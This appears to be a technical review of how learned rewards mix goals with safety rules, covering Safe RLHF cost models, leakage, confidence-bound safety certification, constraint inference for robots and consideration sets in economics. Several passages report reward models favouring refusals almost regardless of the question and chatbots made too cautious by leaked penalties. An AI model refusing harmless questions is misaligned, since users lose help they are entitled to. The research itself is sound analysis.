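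They also blame the comparisons. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they argue that ranking can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero. This part of their explanation is weaker, because every comparison in the loss that Dai and colleagues give includes both answers' labels, so the labels' share doesn't shrink as the number of answers grows. The two kinds of data also don't conflict in principle, since a model can give all the safe answers negative costs and still rank them. Ranking could push a safe answer's cost above zero only if there were another problem, such as contradictory labels, a network that can't fit every answer or a penalty on large scores.

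Pandit and colleagues replace the comparisons with a classifier that learns only from safe and unsafe labels. Human evaluators preferred the resulting chatbot to those trained with other methods about 60% of the time. Dai and colleagues had earlier used a classifier's output as the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm. The labels may explain part of the difference, because Pandit and colleagues count any information that could help a wrongdoer as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. That removes one source of disagreement but makes the rule stricter.

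### Why separate labels can still mix the two

The same people judge how helpful and how safe each answer is, so one judgement can influence the other. Under the BeaverTails annotation guide, a bare refusal counts as safe, but an answer with more advice and objective facts counts as safer. Advice and facts also make an answer more helpful, so the cost ranking includes some helpfulness by design.

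Ji and colleagues asked annotators to ignore law, morality and safety when ranking answers for helpfulness, so a detailed plan for a crime counts as more helpful than a vague one. Someone who has just seen the plan labelled unsafe may find it hard to rank it highly for helpfulness. Dai and colleagues learned from early discussions with their annotation team that annotators may struggle with artificially separated dimensions, so they wrote guides with examples. If some annotators still mark harmful answers as unhelpful, the reward model learns to subtract part of the cost.

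The choice of prompts also makes harm hard to separate from helpfulness. BeaverTails draws on more than 28,000 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. On such prompts, a refusal is usually safe but unhelpful, while a detailed answer is often both helpful and harmful. A cost model can therefore fit the labels by giving refusals a low cost and detailed answers a high one, without learning which details are dangerous.

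The PKU-SafeRLHF data contains both rankings for the same pairs, so anyone with the data could measure how closely the two rankings follow each other. The correlations that Ji and colleagues report between categories of harm, such as 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime, don't measure that.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, or both. They tested the models on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. The models trained only on harmlessness favoured refusals almost regardless of the question. They scored the right response above the alternative 98.67% of the time when it was a refusal, but only 5.76% of the time when it was an answer, where chance would give 50%.

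Training one model on both kinds of comparison didn't reliably preserve what the specialised models had learned. Of the cases that at least one specialised model got right, the combined model also got about 62% right on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. Nearly half of the neurons that were most active for one objective were also among the most active for the other. That overlap alone proves little, because some neurons may be active on any text. But when the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity into the combined model, activity from the helpful model moved its behaviour in one direction and activity from the harmless model moved it in the opposite direction.

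Safe RLHF avoids this competition inside a single network by training two. It can't remove mixing that is already in the labels.

### When the reward already contains part of the cost

A short derivation shows what happens when the learned reward includes some of the cost. Let r be the true helpfulness and c the true cost, and suppose the learned reward is r − ac, where a measures the leakage. Assume that the learned cost and the threshold are correct, that a is the same for every answer, and that training finds the best behaviour for each multiplier and then adjusts the multiplier until the rule holds. With a multiplier of m, the chatbot maximises

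(r − ac) − mc = r − (a + m)c.

The total penalty on harm is therefore a + m. If enforcing the rule requires a total penalty of λ, the multiplier m settles at λ − a, provided this isn't negative.

Suppose a = 0.5. If the rule needs a multiplier of 0.8, training settles at 0.3, so the total is still 0.8 and the chatbot behaves exactly as it would have without leakage. If the rule needs only 0.3, the multiplier would have to be −0.2 to compensate. Multipliers can't be negative, so it falls to zero (or, with Dai and colleagues' update, very close to it). The penalty stays at 0.5, which makes the chatbot too cautious.

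Suppose a chatbot chooses how much detail x to give in an answer. The answer's helpfulness is x − ½x² and its cost is x, so if the total penalty per unit of cost is p, the best choice is x = 1 − p.

| Threshold | Multiplier the rule needs | Multiplier after leakage of 0.5 | Detail without leakage | Detail with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
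| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.7, leakage lowers the chatbot's helpfulness from 0.455 to 0.375, a loss of 18%. The developers would see a multiplier near zero and an average cost well below the threshold. A naturally safe chatbot would look the same, so they would have to audit the reward model to find the problem. Relaxing the threshold further wouldn't make the chatbot more helpful.

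The multiplier can correct leakage only if the leakage is the same for all questions. Suppose half the questions are about drugs and half about fraud, and annotators mark harmful answers as unhelpful only when the answers are about drugs. With a threshold of 0.4 on the average, the chatbot should choose x = 0.4 for both topics. Instead, the multiplier settles at 0.35, and the chatbot gives too little detail about drugs (0.15) and too much about fraud (0.65). The average is still 0.4, so the rule appears to be working.

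### When the cost contains part of the reward

Leakage in the other direction can make a chatbot unsafe. Suppose the learned cost is c − 0.5r, because annotators treat helpful answers as less harmful. A limit of 0.2 on the learned cost then allows more harm from more helpful answers. In the same example, the chatbot can raise x to 0.34 before the learned cost reaches the limit. Its true cost is then also 0.34, which is 71% over the true limit, even though its learned cost is still within the limit.

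Safety labels reduce this error, since an unsafe answer should have a positive cost however helpful it is. But the BeaverTails guide can still push the cost of an informative safe answer further below zero, which matters when the rule limits the average cost. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the chatbot meets a threshold of zero even though half its answers are unsafe. Lowering the threshold to −3, as Dai and colleagues did, rules out this pair but not one with costs of −11 and 5.

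Peng and colleagues show that this can happen in training. They started with a chatbot whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average didn't make it safer. They propose replacing each negative cost with zero before averaging, so that a very safe answer can't make up for an unsafe one. With this change, the number of unsafe answers fell. The change should also make any bonus for informative safe answers harmless, because their costs all become zero, but it doesn't address a cost that has leaked into the reward.

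### Allowing for uncertainty in the cost

Developers estimate a chatbot's average cost from a limited number of answers, so a chatbot can seem to meet the threshold by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, the method adds a safety margin to the estimated average cost. Afterwards, it tests the chatbot on prompts set aside earlier and calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a chatbot.

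Suppose the costs of 4,000 test answers have a standard deviation of 5. The bound for 90% confidence is then about 0.10 above the measured average. With a threshold of zero, a chatbot with an average cost of −0.2 passes and one with an average cost of −0.05 fails.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that their method has at most a chosen probability δ of returning a chatbot whose average cost exceeds the threshold. The proof assumes that prompts come from the same distribution in testing and in use, and it treats the sample average as normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the method never returned a chatbot that exceeded the threshold. This is only weak evidence for the guarantee, because the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. Every chatbot passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects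 chatbots that exceed the threshold.

In a separate experiment, the researchers ran HC-RLHF (their method) and Safe RLHF once at each of five thresholds. Both met the thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

The guarantee covers only the average of the learned cost, so it can hold even if the cost model is wrong. If the model has learned to treat helpful answers as less harmful, a larger test estimates that average more precisely without correcting the error.

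The cost model in these experiments has another weakness. Chittepu and colleagues trained it only on comparisons, leaving out the terms for safe and unsafe labels. Adding 3 to every cost would therefore leave the comparison loss unchanged but turn a certified average of −1 into a failing average of 2. Because the data don't determine this constant, a threshold of zero doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. Restoring the safety labels would fix this without affecting the confidence test.

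### Learning the threshold as well

In robotics, people may be able to judge which of two runs was safer even if they can't write down the cost or the threshold. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, infer the cost and the threshold from comparisons of whole runs and a safe or unsafe label for each run. They set the threshold to zero and learn a cost that is negative for safe runs and positive for unsafe ones. As before, shifting the cost and the threshold by the same amount doesn't change the rule.

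The rule limits the average cost, but the labels show only which runs are worse than others and which are unsafe. Suppose nine of ten runs each have a cost of −1 and the tenth is unsafe. If the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the robot keeps the rule. If it has a cost of 15, the average is 0.6 and the robot breaks the rule. The order and the labels are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the robot keeps the rule. If people made random mistakes of the kind that the Bradley–Terry model describes, the frequency of those mistakes would reveal how far apart two costs were. Li and colleagues assume that people make no mistakes, so their data lack this information.

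They argue that the standard method tends to make the spread of costs too symmetrical. Real costs often have a long tail, because one collision can leave a robot in a position where it is likely to have another. When they do, the standard method underestimates the average cost and allows too much risk.

Their solution is to replace −log σ(C) in the loss with −log σ(C − δ), which pushes the costs of unsafe runs further above zero. Here δ is a positive number unrelated to the δ in HC-RLHF. The table shows the true average cost after training on three simulated navigation tasks. The standard method here is Safe RLHF's way of learning the cost, and RLSF is an earlier method that learns a cost with only two values.

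| Task | True limit | Robot trained with the true cost | Li and colleagues | Safe RLHF's cost learning | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 18.50 | 26.97 | 8.20 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 34.86 | 41.85 | 20.05 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 37.51 | 50.78 | 4.26 |

Safe RLHF's cost learning exceeded the limit in all three tasks. RLSF was so cautious that it earned very little reward, and its reward on the Button task was negative. The new method came close to the limit without exceeding it.

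The result depends on δ. With δ = 0 the method underestimates the risk, and with δ = 2 it becomes too cautious. Li and colleagues compared the learned costs with the true ones and found that δ = 1 worked best, but an engineer with only human judgements couldn't make that comparison. During later training, the method adjusts δ to match the share of runs that people label unsafe. That share measures how often the robot breaks the rule, but not how badly.

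Li and colleagues took the reward as given in the robot tasks, so they didn't have to separate it from the cost. They also ran a small test with a chatbot, using the Safe RLHF data and another AI model as the judge. Their method's win rate for harmlessness was 82.1%, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and the two were almost equal on helpfulness. Changing the shape of the learned cost can correct an underestimated risk, but it can't remove a penalty for harm that the reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings.

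## Which additional data separate goals from rules?

Behaviour and overall judgements reveal at most the combined reward. To split it into a goal and a rule, an observer needs data in which one changes while the other stays the same. For example, an employer could change the rule by lifting a cap on motorway use for a month, which wouldn't affect the driver's taste for motorways, or change the goal by sending the driver to a new district with the same speed limit. Separate labels for helpfulness and harm serve the same purpose, because annotators judge one while setting the other aside.

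Data from varied tasks can separate goals from rules only if the observer also knows something about what changed between tasks and what didn't. If an observer records ten tasks that share a rule but knows nothing about the ten goals, an explanation without rules still fits, because the observer can give each task a single reward that combines its goal with the rule.

### Several tasks under one rule

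In 2018, Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning one rule from several tasks. Their example was a self-driving car that has to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. Kim and colleagues later developed a general method, using the example of a kitchen robot that must never break plates. They assume that the learner knows each task's reward and that the dynamics and the rule are the same across tasks.

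Suppose a van driver can cross town by a bridge, the main road or the market street. The table shows what each route is worth on two kinds of trip.

| Trip | Bridge | Main road | Market street | Route the driver takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the north | 3 | 2 | 1 | Main road |
| To the centre | 4 | 2 | 3 | Market street |

After the trip to the north, the observer can conclude that the bridge is forbidden, because the driver gave up a point to avoid it. But a rule against both the bridge and the market street fits equally well. The trip to the centre excludes that rule and gives further evidence that the bridge is forbidden. No number of extra trips on which the market street was the worst route would have helped.

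With K tasks, the method of Kim and colleagues solves

max over c, min over π₁…π_K, max over λ₁…λ_K of Σᵢ [J(Eᵢ, rᵢ − λᵢc) − J(πᵢ, rᵢ − λᵢc)],

where J(π, f) is the total of f that a policy π collects, Eᵢ is the expert's policy for task i, and πᵢ is the learner's. The method first discards every candidate cost under which any expert breaks the rule. It then trains one policy per task under the current rule, looks for the cost that best separates all these policies from all the experts, and repeats. There is a single cost but a separate multiplier for each task. Lindner and colleagues' proof that one penalty can't serve two goals therefore doesn't apply.

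The main test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as one violation. Ten tasks led from starting points on the left to different cells on the right. A network that learned from a single task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. When it learned from all ten, it recovered the maze approximately, and the robot matched the experts' rewards and violations.

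The researchers also learned ten rules separately and combined them, either by averaging them or by taking the highest cost in each cell. Neither method worked, probably because a corridor that one expert used was forbidden under most of the other nine rules. Taking the lowest cost in each cell would have made more sense, since one expert's visit shows that a cell is allowed, but they don't report trying it.

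In two simpler tests, on a speed limit and a position limit, one task was enough. The researchers allowed only rules that were linear in the robot's speed or position, and this assumption made extra tasks unnecessary.

Recovering an arbitrary rule exactly requires a far more varied set of experts. Lemma 3.2 in the paper requires as many experts as there are combinations of state and action, which is 144 for the earlier grid of 36 cells with four moves. The rule must restrict what each expert does, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. In the discounted problems used so far, even meeting these conditions would determine the cost only up to shaping, as with a reward.

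Kim and colleagues argue that a robot needs the right rule only in places it has a reason to visit, so exact recovery is the wrong aim. If tasks are drawn at random from some distribution, the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. A robot that follows the learned rule does almost as well as the experts, in both reward and safety, on new tasks from the same distribution. This result holds on average, so the robot could still do badly on a rare task.

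More recordings of the same tasks help separate goals from rules only up to a point. When Shah and colleagues gave their method more paths from the same two types of expert, the share of allowed tiles that it wrongly banned fell at first and then levelled off, because neither type had a reason to visit the remaining tiles.

### Several environments under one reward

An observer can also keep the goal fixed and change the surroundings. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that make exponential choices without any rules. In environment i, the reward then satisfies

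r(s, a) = log πᵢ(a|s) + vᵢ(s) − γᵢ Eᵢ[vᵢ(s′)],

where πᵢ is the agent's policy and vᵢ(s) is the value the agent can still expect from state s. The observer sees the policy but not the values, so with one environment they can be anything. This is the freedom that shaping describes. If two agents have the same reward in different environments, the two right-hand sides must be equal. That gives one equation for each state and action, with only two unknowns for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that the equations fix the reward up to a constant if the environments, or the agents' discount factors, differ in the right way.

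The depot from the earlier example shows why a different discount factor helps. With γ = 0.9, a false reward that takes away 9 points for arriving and adds 10 for leaving has no effect on behaviour. If this reward were real, a less patient driver with γ = 0.5 would value the 10 points at only 5, lose 4 points on each visit, and tend to avoid the depot. An observer who sees that this driver doesn't avoid it can reject the false reward. With γ = 0.89, the loss would be only 0.1 points per visit, and the observer would need much more data to notice its effect.

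Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. They put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix. For S states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2S − 1, meaning that 2S − 1 of its rows are independent. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states, the rank was always the required 35. On a grid of 100 cells, two experts were enough to identify the reward up to a constant when one expert's moves went astray 20% of the time and the other's 40%.

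No number of environments is enough to recover the reward if the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather. A driver who gets an extra point on every rainy day behaves no differently, because nothing the driver does changes how often it rains. Rolland and colleagues show that this often doesn't matter. They observed four experts on a grid under different wind patterns and could not recover the true reward, but the reward they inferred still produced the best behaviour under new winds.

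The methods in both papers require agents that share a reward, which is a strong assumption to make about two people. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one person whose surroundings change over time.

Neither paper allows for an unknown rule, and the effect of such a rule depends on its form. If the rule acts as a fixed penalty, the equations hold for the combined reward, so more environments remove the shaping but never separate the penalty from the goal. If the rule is a ban, the forbidden actions have zero probability, so the logarithms of their probabilities are undefined and the observer has to drop those equations. The remaining equations may still determine the reward of the permitted actions, but not how much the agent wanted the forbidden ones.

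A cap is easier to distinguish from a goal because its multiplier changes with the environment. With one side street, the driver who values the motorway at 2 and is capped at three mornings in four behaves exactly like one who values it at 1.10 and has no rule. The table shows what happens when the town opens more side streets, each worth 0.

| Side streets | Motorway use, no rule | Motorway use, with the cap | Value of the motorway to the capped driver, if an observer assumes no rule |
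|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 60% | 75% | 1.79 |
| 4 | 43% | 65% | 2.00 |

No single reward explains the capped driver in all three towns without a rule. With four side streets, the cap no longer binds and the observer sees the true value of 2. Under Cao and colleagues' theorem, a reward consistent with both agents either doesn't exist or is fixed up to a constant, so such a contradiction can occur.

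A contradiction can also come from a wrong model of choice. A driver who sees all side streets as interchangeable might treat two as one option and stay at 75% without any cap. But this driver would also stay at 75% with four side streets, so the last row distinguishes the two explanations.

### Several people under one rule

People differ in their goals without anyone having to set them different tasks. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use this to find a shared safety rule in comparisons from many users. They write each user's reward as

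r = r_user + r_share,

where r_user differs between users and r_share is the same for all. They acknowledge that the split isn't unique. If every user likes smooth driving, for example, that liking could belong to either part. They settle the matter by assuming that the shared part is about safety, with a penalty of K for each unsafe step and zero for any other.

Their Theorem 4.2 shows when a single reward model, trained on all users' pooled comparisons, learns this rule. Let L be the number of steps in a run and M the largest personal reward or penalty for one step. On a user's personal goal, a safe run scores at least −LM and an unsafe run scores at most LM. If K is more than 2LM, every user still prefers the safe run. With unlimited data, the model then scores every safe run above every unsafe one. For runs of 50 steps with personal rewards between −1 and 1, K must be more than 100.

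The model also learns whatever the majority wants. Lin and Brown build on an earlier result that such a model ranks options by their average chance of winning a comparison. Suppose users compare a fast journey, a moderate one, a scenic one and one through a forbidden street. Commuters rank them in that order, while tourists reverse the order of the first three. If there are ten commuters for every tourist, the journeys' average chances of winning are 83%, 63%, 42% and 13%, counting a comparison of a journey with itself as half a win. The model ranks the forbidden street last, as it should, but it ranks the other three journeys as the commuters do.

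Theorem 4.3 gives a share of the data above which one group's ranking takes over completely:

p > (n − 1)/(m + n).

Here n is the number of possible runs, and m is the smallest number of runs that the group ranks between any pair on which users disagree. In the example, n = 4 and m = 0, so the theorem requires 75%, although any majority of commuters would be enough. A tighter bound in the paper's appendix, for users who are never indifferent, gives the correct figure of one half. With 100 runs and m = 0, the theorem requires 99%, so it doesn't by itself show that a tenfold majority will take over.

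Lin and Brown trained reward models on data in which one group contributed ten times as much as the others. In one environment, the majority wanted a robot to stand still and the minority wanted it to run, while both wanted it to stay out of certain areas. The model scored safe behavior above unsafe behavior, but it also scored the majority's preferred behavior too highly. If engineers add this reward to the reward for a new task, the robot will be rewarded for standing still as well as for staying safe.

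Lin and Brown therefore combine skills instead of rewards. Their method groups users by the pattern of their comparisons and trains one policy, or skill, for each group. For a new task, another policy, trained only on that task's reward, chooses which skill to follow at each step. Every available skill avoids the unsafe states, so the new behaviour should too.

The table shows averages over six simulated environments. Task reward is scaled so that a random policy earns 0 and a learner with the true safety reward earns 1. Violations are relative to a learner that ignores safety.

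| What the robot learned from | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward and the true safety reward | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| New task's reward plus a reward learned from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| New task's reward plus a reward learned from mixed comparisons, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combined skills, trained through a reward model | 0.93 | 0.03 |
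| Combined skills, trained directly on comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Combining skills was better on average than adding a reward learned from mixed comparisons, although in two of the six environments adding the reward earned more and also caused no violations. Combining skills had a clearer advantage when the data were unbalanced. A tenfold majority changed the average scores for combined skills by less than 0.02 but worsened those for added rewards by at least 0.1. Safety-only comparisons did better than either method, so asking people to judge safety separately still looks preferable where they can do so.

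Lin and Brown also ran a small test in which an agent chose between safe and harmful chatbot answers. One user supplied 80% of the comparisons. With their method, the agent never chose a harmful answer and scored 0.75 on the new tasks. An agent that ignored safety scored 0.95, with a safety cost of 0.24.

A goal everyone shares looks like a rule, which is the weak point of this approach. Lin and Brown chose users with opposite goals, such as running forwards and running backwards, so the users had little to agree on besides safety. Real users agree on much more. If every driver avoids the bumpy back road from the earlier example, no skill includes it, and the robot can't take it even for an urgent parcel. More drivers who avoid the road won't reveal the mistake. The observer needs to see a driver who doesn't mind bumps or has enough to gain from using the road.

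Conversely, a rule that applies only to some people can look like their personal preference. If cars are allowed to cross a weak bridge but lorries are not, lorry drivers seem to avoid it by choice. A robot lorry that combines every driver's skills could then copy the car drivers and cross.

### Options that people never considered

Economists have a similar problem when they study shoppers. Someone who never buys a product may dislike it or may never have considered it. The products a shopper compares are called the consideration set. This set works like a hard constraint, because the shopper won't buy a product outside it, however good it is.

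Suppose 25% of shoppers buy a new brand of coffee instead of their usual one. Perhaps all the shoppers considered it and a quarter preferred it, or perhaps only half considered it and half of those preferred it. The share of buyers is m × σ(v), where m is the share who consider the brand, v is how much better they find it than the usual one, and σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model. From sales at one price, we can estimate only the product m × σ(v), not m and v separately.

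Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) explain in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?* that researchers used to need either surveys of what people had considered or restrictions on how a product's attributes affect consideration or utility. An exclusion restriction, for example, is the assumption that some variable affects only consideration or only utility.

For example, shoppers may look at the price only once they are considering the coffee, so the price affects v but not m. A price cut worth 2 points then raises sales to 71% if everyone was considering the coffee, but only to 44% if half were. As the cut grows, sales approach 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. Shelf position might instead affect m but not v. If the shop puts the coffee where nobody can miss it, sales stay at 25% in the first case and double in the second.

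Abaluck and Adams-Prassl found a way to do without such a variable. If shoppers consider every product, a rise in the price of product 2 should affect sales of product 1 exactly as much as the same rise in the price of product 1 affects sales of product 2. This symmetry fails when a price also changes what people consider.

Suppose shoppers always consider their usual coffee but look at a new one only if something prompts them, such as a rise in the usual coffee's price. At current prices, half of shoppers look (m = 0.5), and half of those buy the new coffee (σ = 0.5). If the new coffee's price rises slightly, the usual coffee gains m × σ(1 − σ) = 0.125 in market share per unit of price. If the usual coffee's price rises instead, the new one gains the same 0.125 plus the effect of the extra attention. If each unit of price makes another 10% of all shoppers look, that effect is 0.1 × 0.5 =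 0.05. The researcher can therefore use sales alone to find the difference between the two gains, 0.05, and divide it by the new coffee's share, 0.25. The result, 0.2, is the proportional rate at which the share of shoppers who look grows per unit of price. If there is a price at which everyone looks, adding up such changes also gives the share itself.

In the working-paper version, Abaluck and Adams (2017) used only data on people's final choices in a lab experiment to recover both their preferences and the probability that they considered each option. They also applied the method to hotel bookings on Expedia and to Medicare drug insurance.

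The method assumes that the product shoppers buy doesn't affect how much they value the money they have left. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, show that without this assumption, the symmetry can fail even when shoppers consider every product. In the coffee example, the two responses are 0.175 and 0.125, a ratio of 1.4. The same ratio would arise if shoppers considered every product but leftover money were worth 40% more to those who buy the usual coffee. Symmetry also doesn't prove that shoppers consider every product, because it can hold when they ignore the same products whatever the prices.

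They also prove that any model in which people ignore a fixed set of products has an equivalent in which people consider everything but value those products very little. This is again the choice between a ban and a large dislike. A big enough subsidy can separate the two models, because it would get people to buy products they value very little but not products they never consider.

Bhattacharya and Martin show that some questions don't require the distinction. To calculate how much money would compensate people for a price change, an economist needs to know only demand at various prices and incomes, as long as the consideration sets stay the same.

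In the van example, a bonus for each motorway trip could change only the goal, and lifting the cap could change only the rule, but the data can't confirm that either has only that effect. If the employer lifts the cap only in weeks with urgent parcels, the goal and the rule change together, and the observer may attribute the whole increase in motorway use to lifting the cap.

### Choosing which behaviour to observe

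An observer who can choose the situations, instead of taking whatever variation there is, may need far fewer of them. Amin and Singh (2016) prove this for rewards in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the learner can set any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. If the learner has to choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

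Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, do something similar for rules. Their learner chooses where a demonstration starts and ends, and the demonstrator finds the way between. It repeats four steps:

1. It uses the KKT conditions to find points where earlier demonstrations touched the edge of a forbidden region.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to these points. This is a statistical model that gives both an estimate of the rule and a measure of uncertainty at every location.
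3. It draws several possible rules from the model and finds the most uncertain point on the edge of each.
4. It picks a start and an end so that the shortest permitted path should touch the edge near that point, and asks for a demonstration.

The researchers compared their method with choosing starts and ends at random. Using a simulated wheeled robot, they checked 2,500 points for each of three obstacle shapes. Their method misclassified 1, 0 and 11 points, while random choice misclassified 53, 22 and 127. For a simulated drone, their method had an error rate of 0.8%, compared with 5.8% for random choice. Most of the improvement was near the edges of the obstacles, where random paths seldom go.

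Qiu and colleagues assume the learner knows the demonstrator's objective, which is to keep the path short and smooth. Their method therefore chooses data that distinguish one rule from another, but not a rule from a goal.

An observer could use the same principle for that purpose by choosing situations in which the remaining pairs of goal and rule make the most different predictions. For the two motorway drivers, the observer would choose a town with four side streets over one with two. If the driver is under the cap, an observer who starts with even odds would need about 31 mornings in the town with four side streets to favour the cap by 20 to 1, and about 60 in the town with two.

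## How can a wrong attribution be detected?

A model that wrongly represents a rule as a preference can still fit the data perfectly, so an analyst has to test for this error separately. It makes sense to start with the easiest test, which needs no recordings, and then run the most informative ones, which need new observations.

The rank condition is a published theorem, and several groups have published audits that use matched pairs of answers to test reward models. The tests done after fitting are standard practice in psychology, but using them to tell goals from rules is an extension of that practice. The stakes test follows from the arithmetic of penalties, and the van examples are calculations, not experiments.

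### Before fitting: the rank condition

An analyst who knows which behaviour a rule restricts can check in advance whether the reward could imitate the rule. Proposition 4.14 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives the check. It uses three matrices with one row for each combination of state and action:

- Φ has one column for each feature of the reward.
- E − γP has one column for each state, and the combinations of its columns are all the possible shapings.
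- Ψ has one column for the cost of each rule.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent columns it has. The condition is

rank[Φ, E − γP, Ψ] = rank Φ + rank[E − γP, Ψ].

If no nonzero reward built from the features is also a combination of shaping and costs, the behaviour determines the reward exactly.

Suppose a van driver chooses between the market street, the main road and a bridge, and the employer caps bridge use at 10% of trips. There is only one state, so shaping adds the same constant to every route, which gives the column (1, 1, 1). The rule counts only bridge trips, so its cost is (0, 0, 1).

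If the only reward feature is (0, 1, 0), a liking for the main road, the three columns are independent. Both sides of the equation equal 3, so the feature passes. Suppose the driver takes the three roads on 22.5%, 67.5% and 10% of trips. The driver then takes the main road three times as often as the market street, so under exponential choice the main road must be worth ln 3, or 1.10, more. The cap does not affect that ratio.

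If the feature is instead (1, 1, 0), a liking for any road except the bridge, it fails, because

(1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 1).

The left side of the condition is now 2 and the right side is 3. Suppose this driver takes the roads on 45%, 45% and 10% of trips. Without a cap, a weight of 1.50 on the feature explains these choices. With the cap, they can be explained by a weight of 0 or by a weight of −2, which would mean the driver prefers the bridge. If the employer lifted the cap, the driver would use the bridge on 10% of trips if the weight were 1.50, 33% if it were 0 and 79% if it were −2.

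On Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's grid, rewards that could be placed on any cell failed the condition for the same reason. They could exactly match the pattern of forbidden cells.

If a feature fails the condition, its attributed weight may be wrong, but the failure doesn't prove it, because the condition counts every rule, including rules that don't bind. For example, if the cap on the bridge were 40% and the driver used the bridge on 10% of trips, the feature (1, 1, 0) would still fail, even though the behaviour would determine its weight. A constant feature such as (1, 1, 1) also fails, but harmlessly, so the analyst should remove it before checking the others.

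Passing the check also has limits, because the proposition assumes that the features can express the true reward, that the agent's choices are noisy in a suitable way, and that the analyst knows the dynamics and the costs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list this last requirement as a limitation. If the rule restricts the main road instead of the bridge, the cost is (0, 1, 0), identical to the feature that passed. An analyst who is unsure of the rule should therefore run the check for every candidate cost. Even then, each pass shows only that the reward would be identifiable if that cost were the right one.

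The condition also only sorts features into pass and fail, without measuring how much data the analyst needs. The feature (1, 0.9, 0) passes, but its angle with the combinations of shaping and cost is only 3°, compared with 45° for (0, 1, 0). A weight of w on it changes the comparison between the market street and the main road by 0.1w, so the analyst needs about 100 times as many trips to estimate w as well as for (0, 1, 0).

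Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that passing the related rank condition for two experts who share a reward in different environments can be misleading. In their example, one of two states is worth 1 point per step, but in both environments the agent's actions have almost no effect on where it goes. The two environments pass the condition, yet a reward with the opposite sign explains both experts almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent with that reward scores about 4.8 points less than the best possible. They propose measuring the angles between the environments' shaping spaces instead of only checking the rank. Measuring the angle between reward features and costs, as in the van example, applies the same idea to rules.

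### Comparing the models on held-out data

After fitting, the analyst can compare three models: a reward with no rules, rules with no preferences, and a reward with rules. The joint model includes the other two as special cases, so it always fits the training data at least as well. To show why such a fit means little, Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give the extreme example of a model with one parameter for every choice a person made, which would fit perfectly and predict nothing. They recommend measuring the fit on data held out from training.

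The choice of held-out data matters a great deal for goals and rules. The table shows three models of the motorway driver that fit equally well in a town with one side street. The last column gives the typical odds in favour of the joint model, if it is true, after 100 held-out mornings in a town with four side streets.

| Model | Motorway use, one side street | Motorway use, four side streets | Odds in favour of the joint model |
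|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only: motorway worth 1.10 | 75% | 43% | 18,000 to 1 |
| Rule only: side streets on at most 1/4 of mornings | 75% | 75% | 13 to 1 |
| Both: motorway worth 2, used on at most 3/4 of mornings | 75% | 65% | – |

If the analyst had held out mornings from the first town instead, the three models would have tied no matter how many mornings were used. The analyst should hold out whole situations, such as a town or a type of trip, rather than a random sample of choices. If the models tie on those, that is a warning sign that the data can't separate the goal from the rule.

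Even a model that wins clearly is only the best of those the analyst tried. If the driver has no cap but treats all the side streets as one option, the rule-only model wins even though there is no rule. Wilson and Collins warn against including weak rival models just for show, and advise simulating every model before collecting data. If the models behave the same in simulation, the experiment needs changing.

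### Moving the reward

A second test measures how much an inferred rule depends on the assumed reward. The analyst shifts each part of the reward by as much as it could plausibly be wrong, infers the rule again and records how much the rule changes. Chaubey and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found that shifting a hundredth of the weight made the solver miss most of the obstacles.

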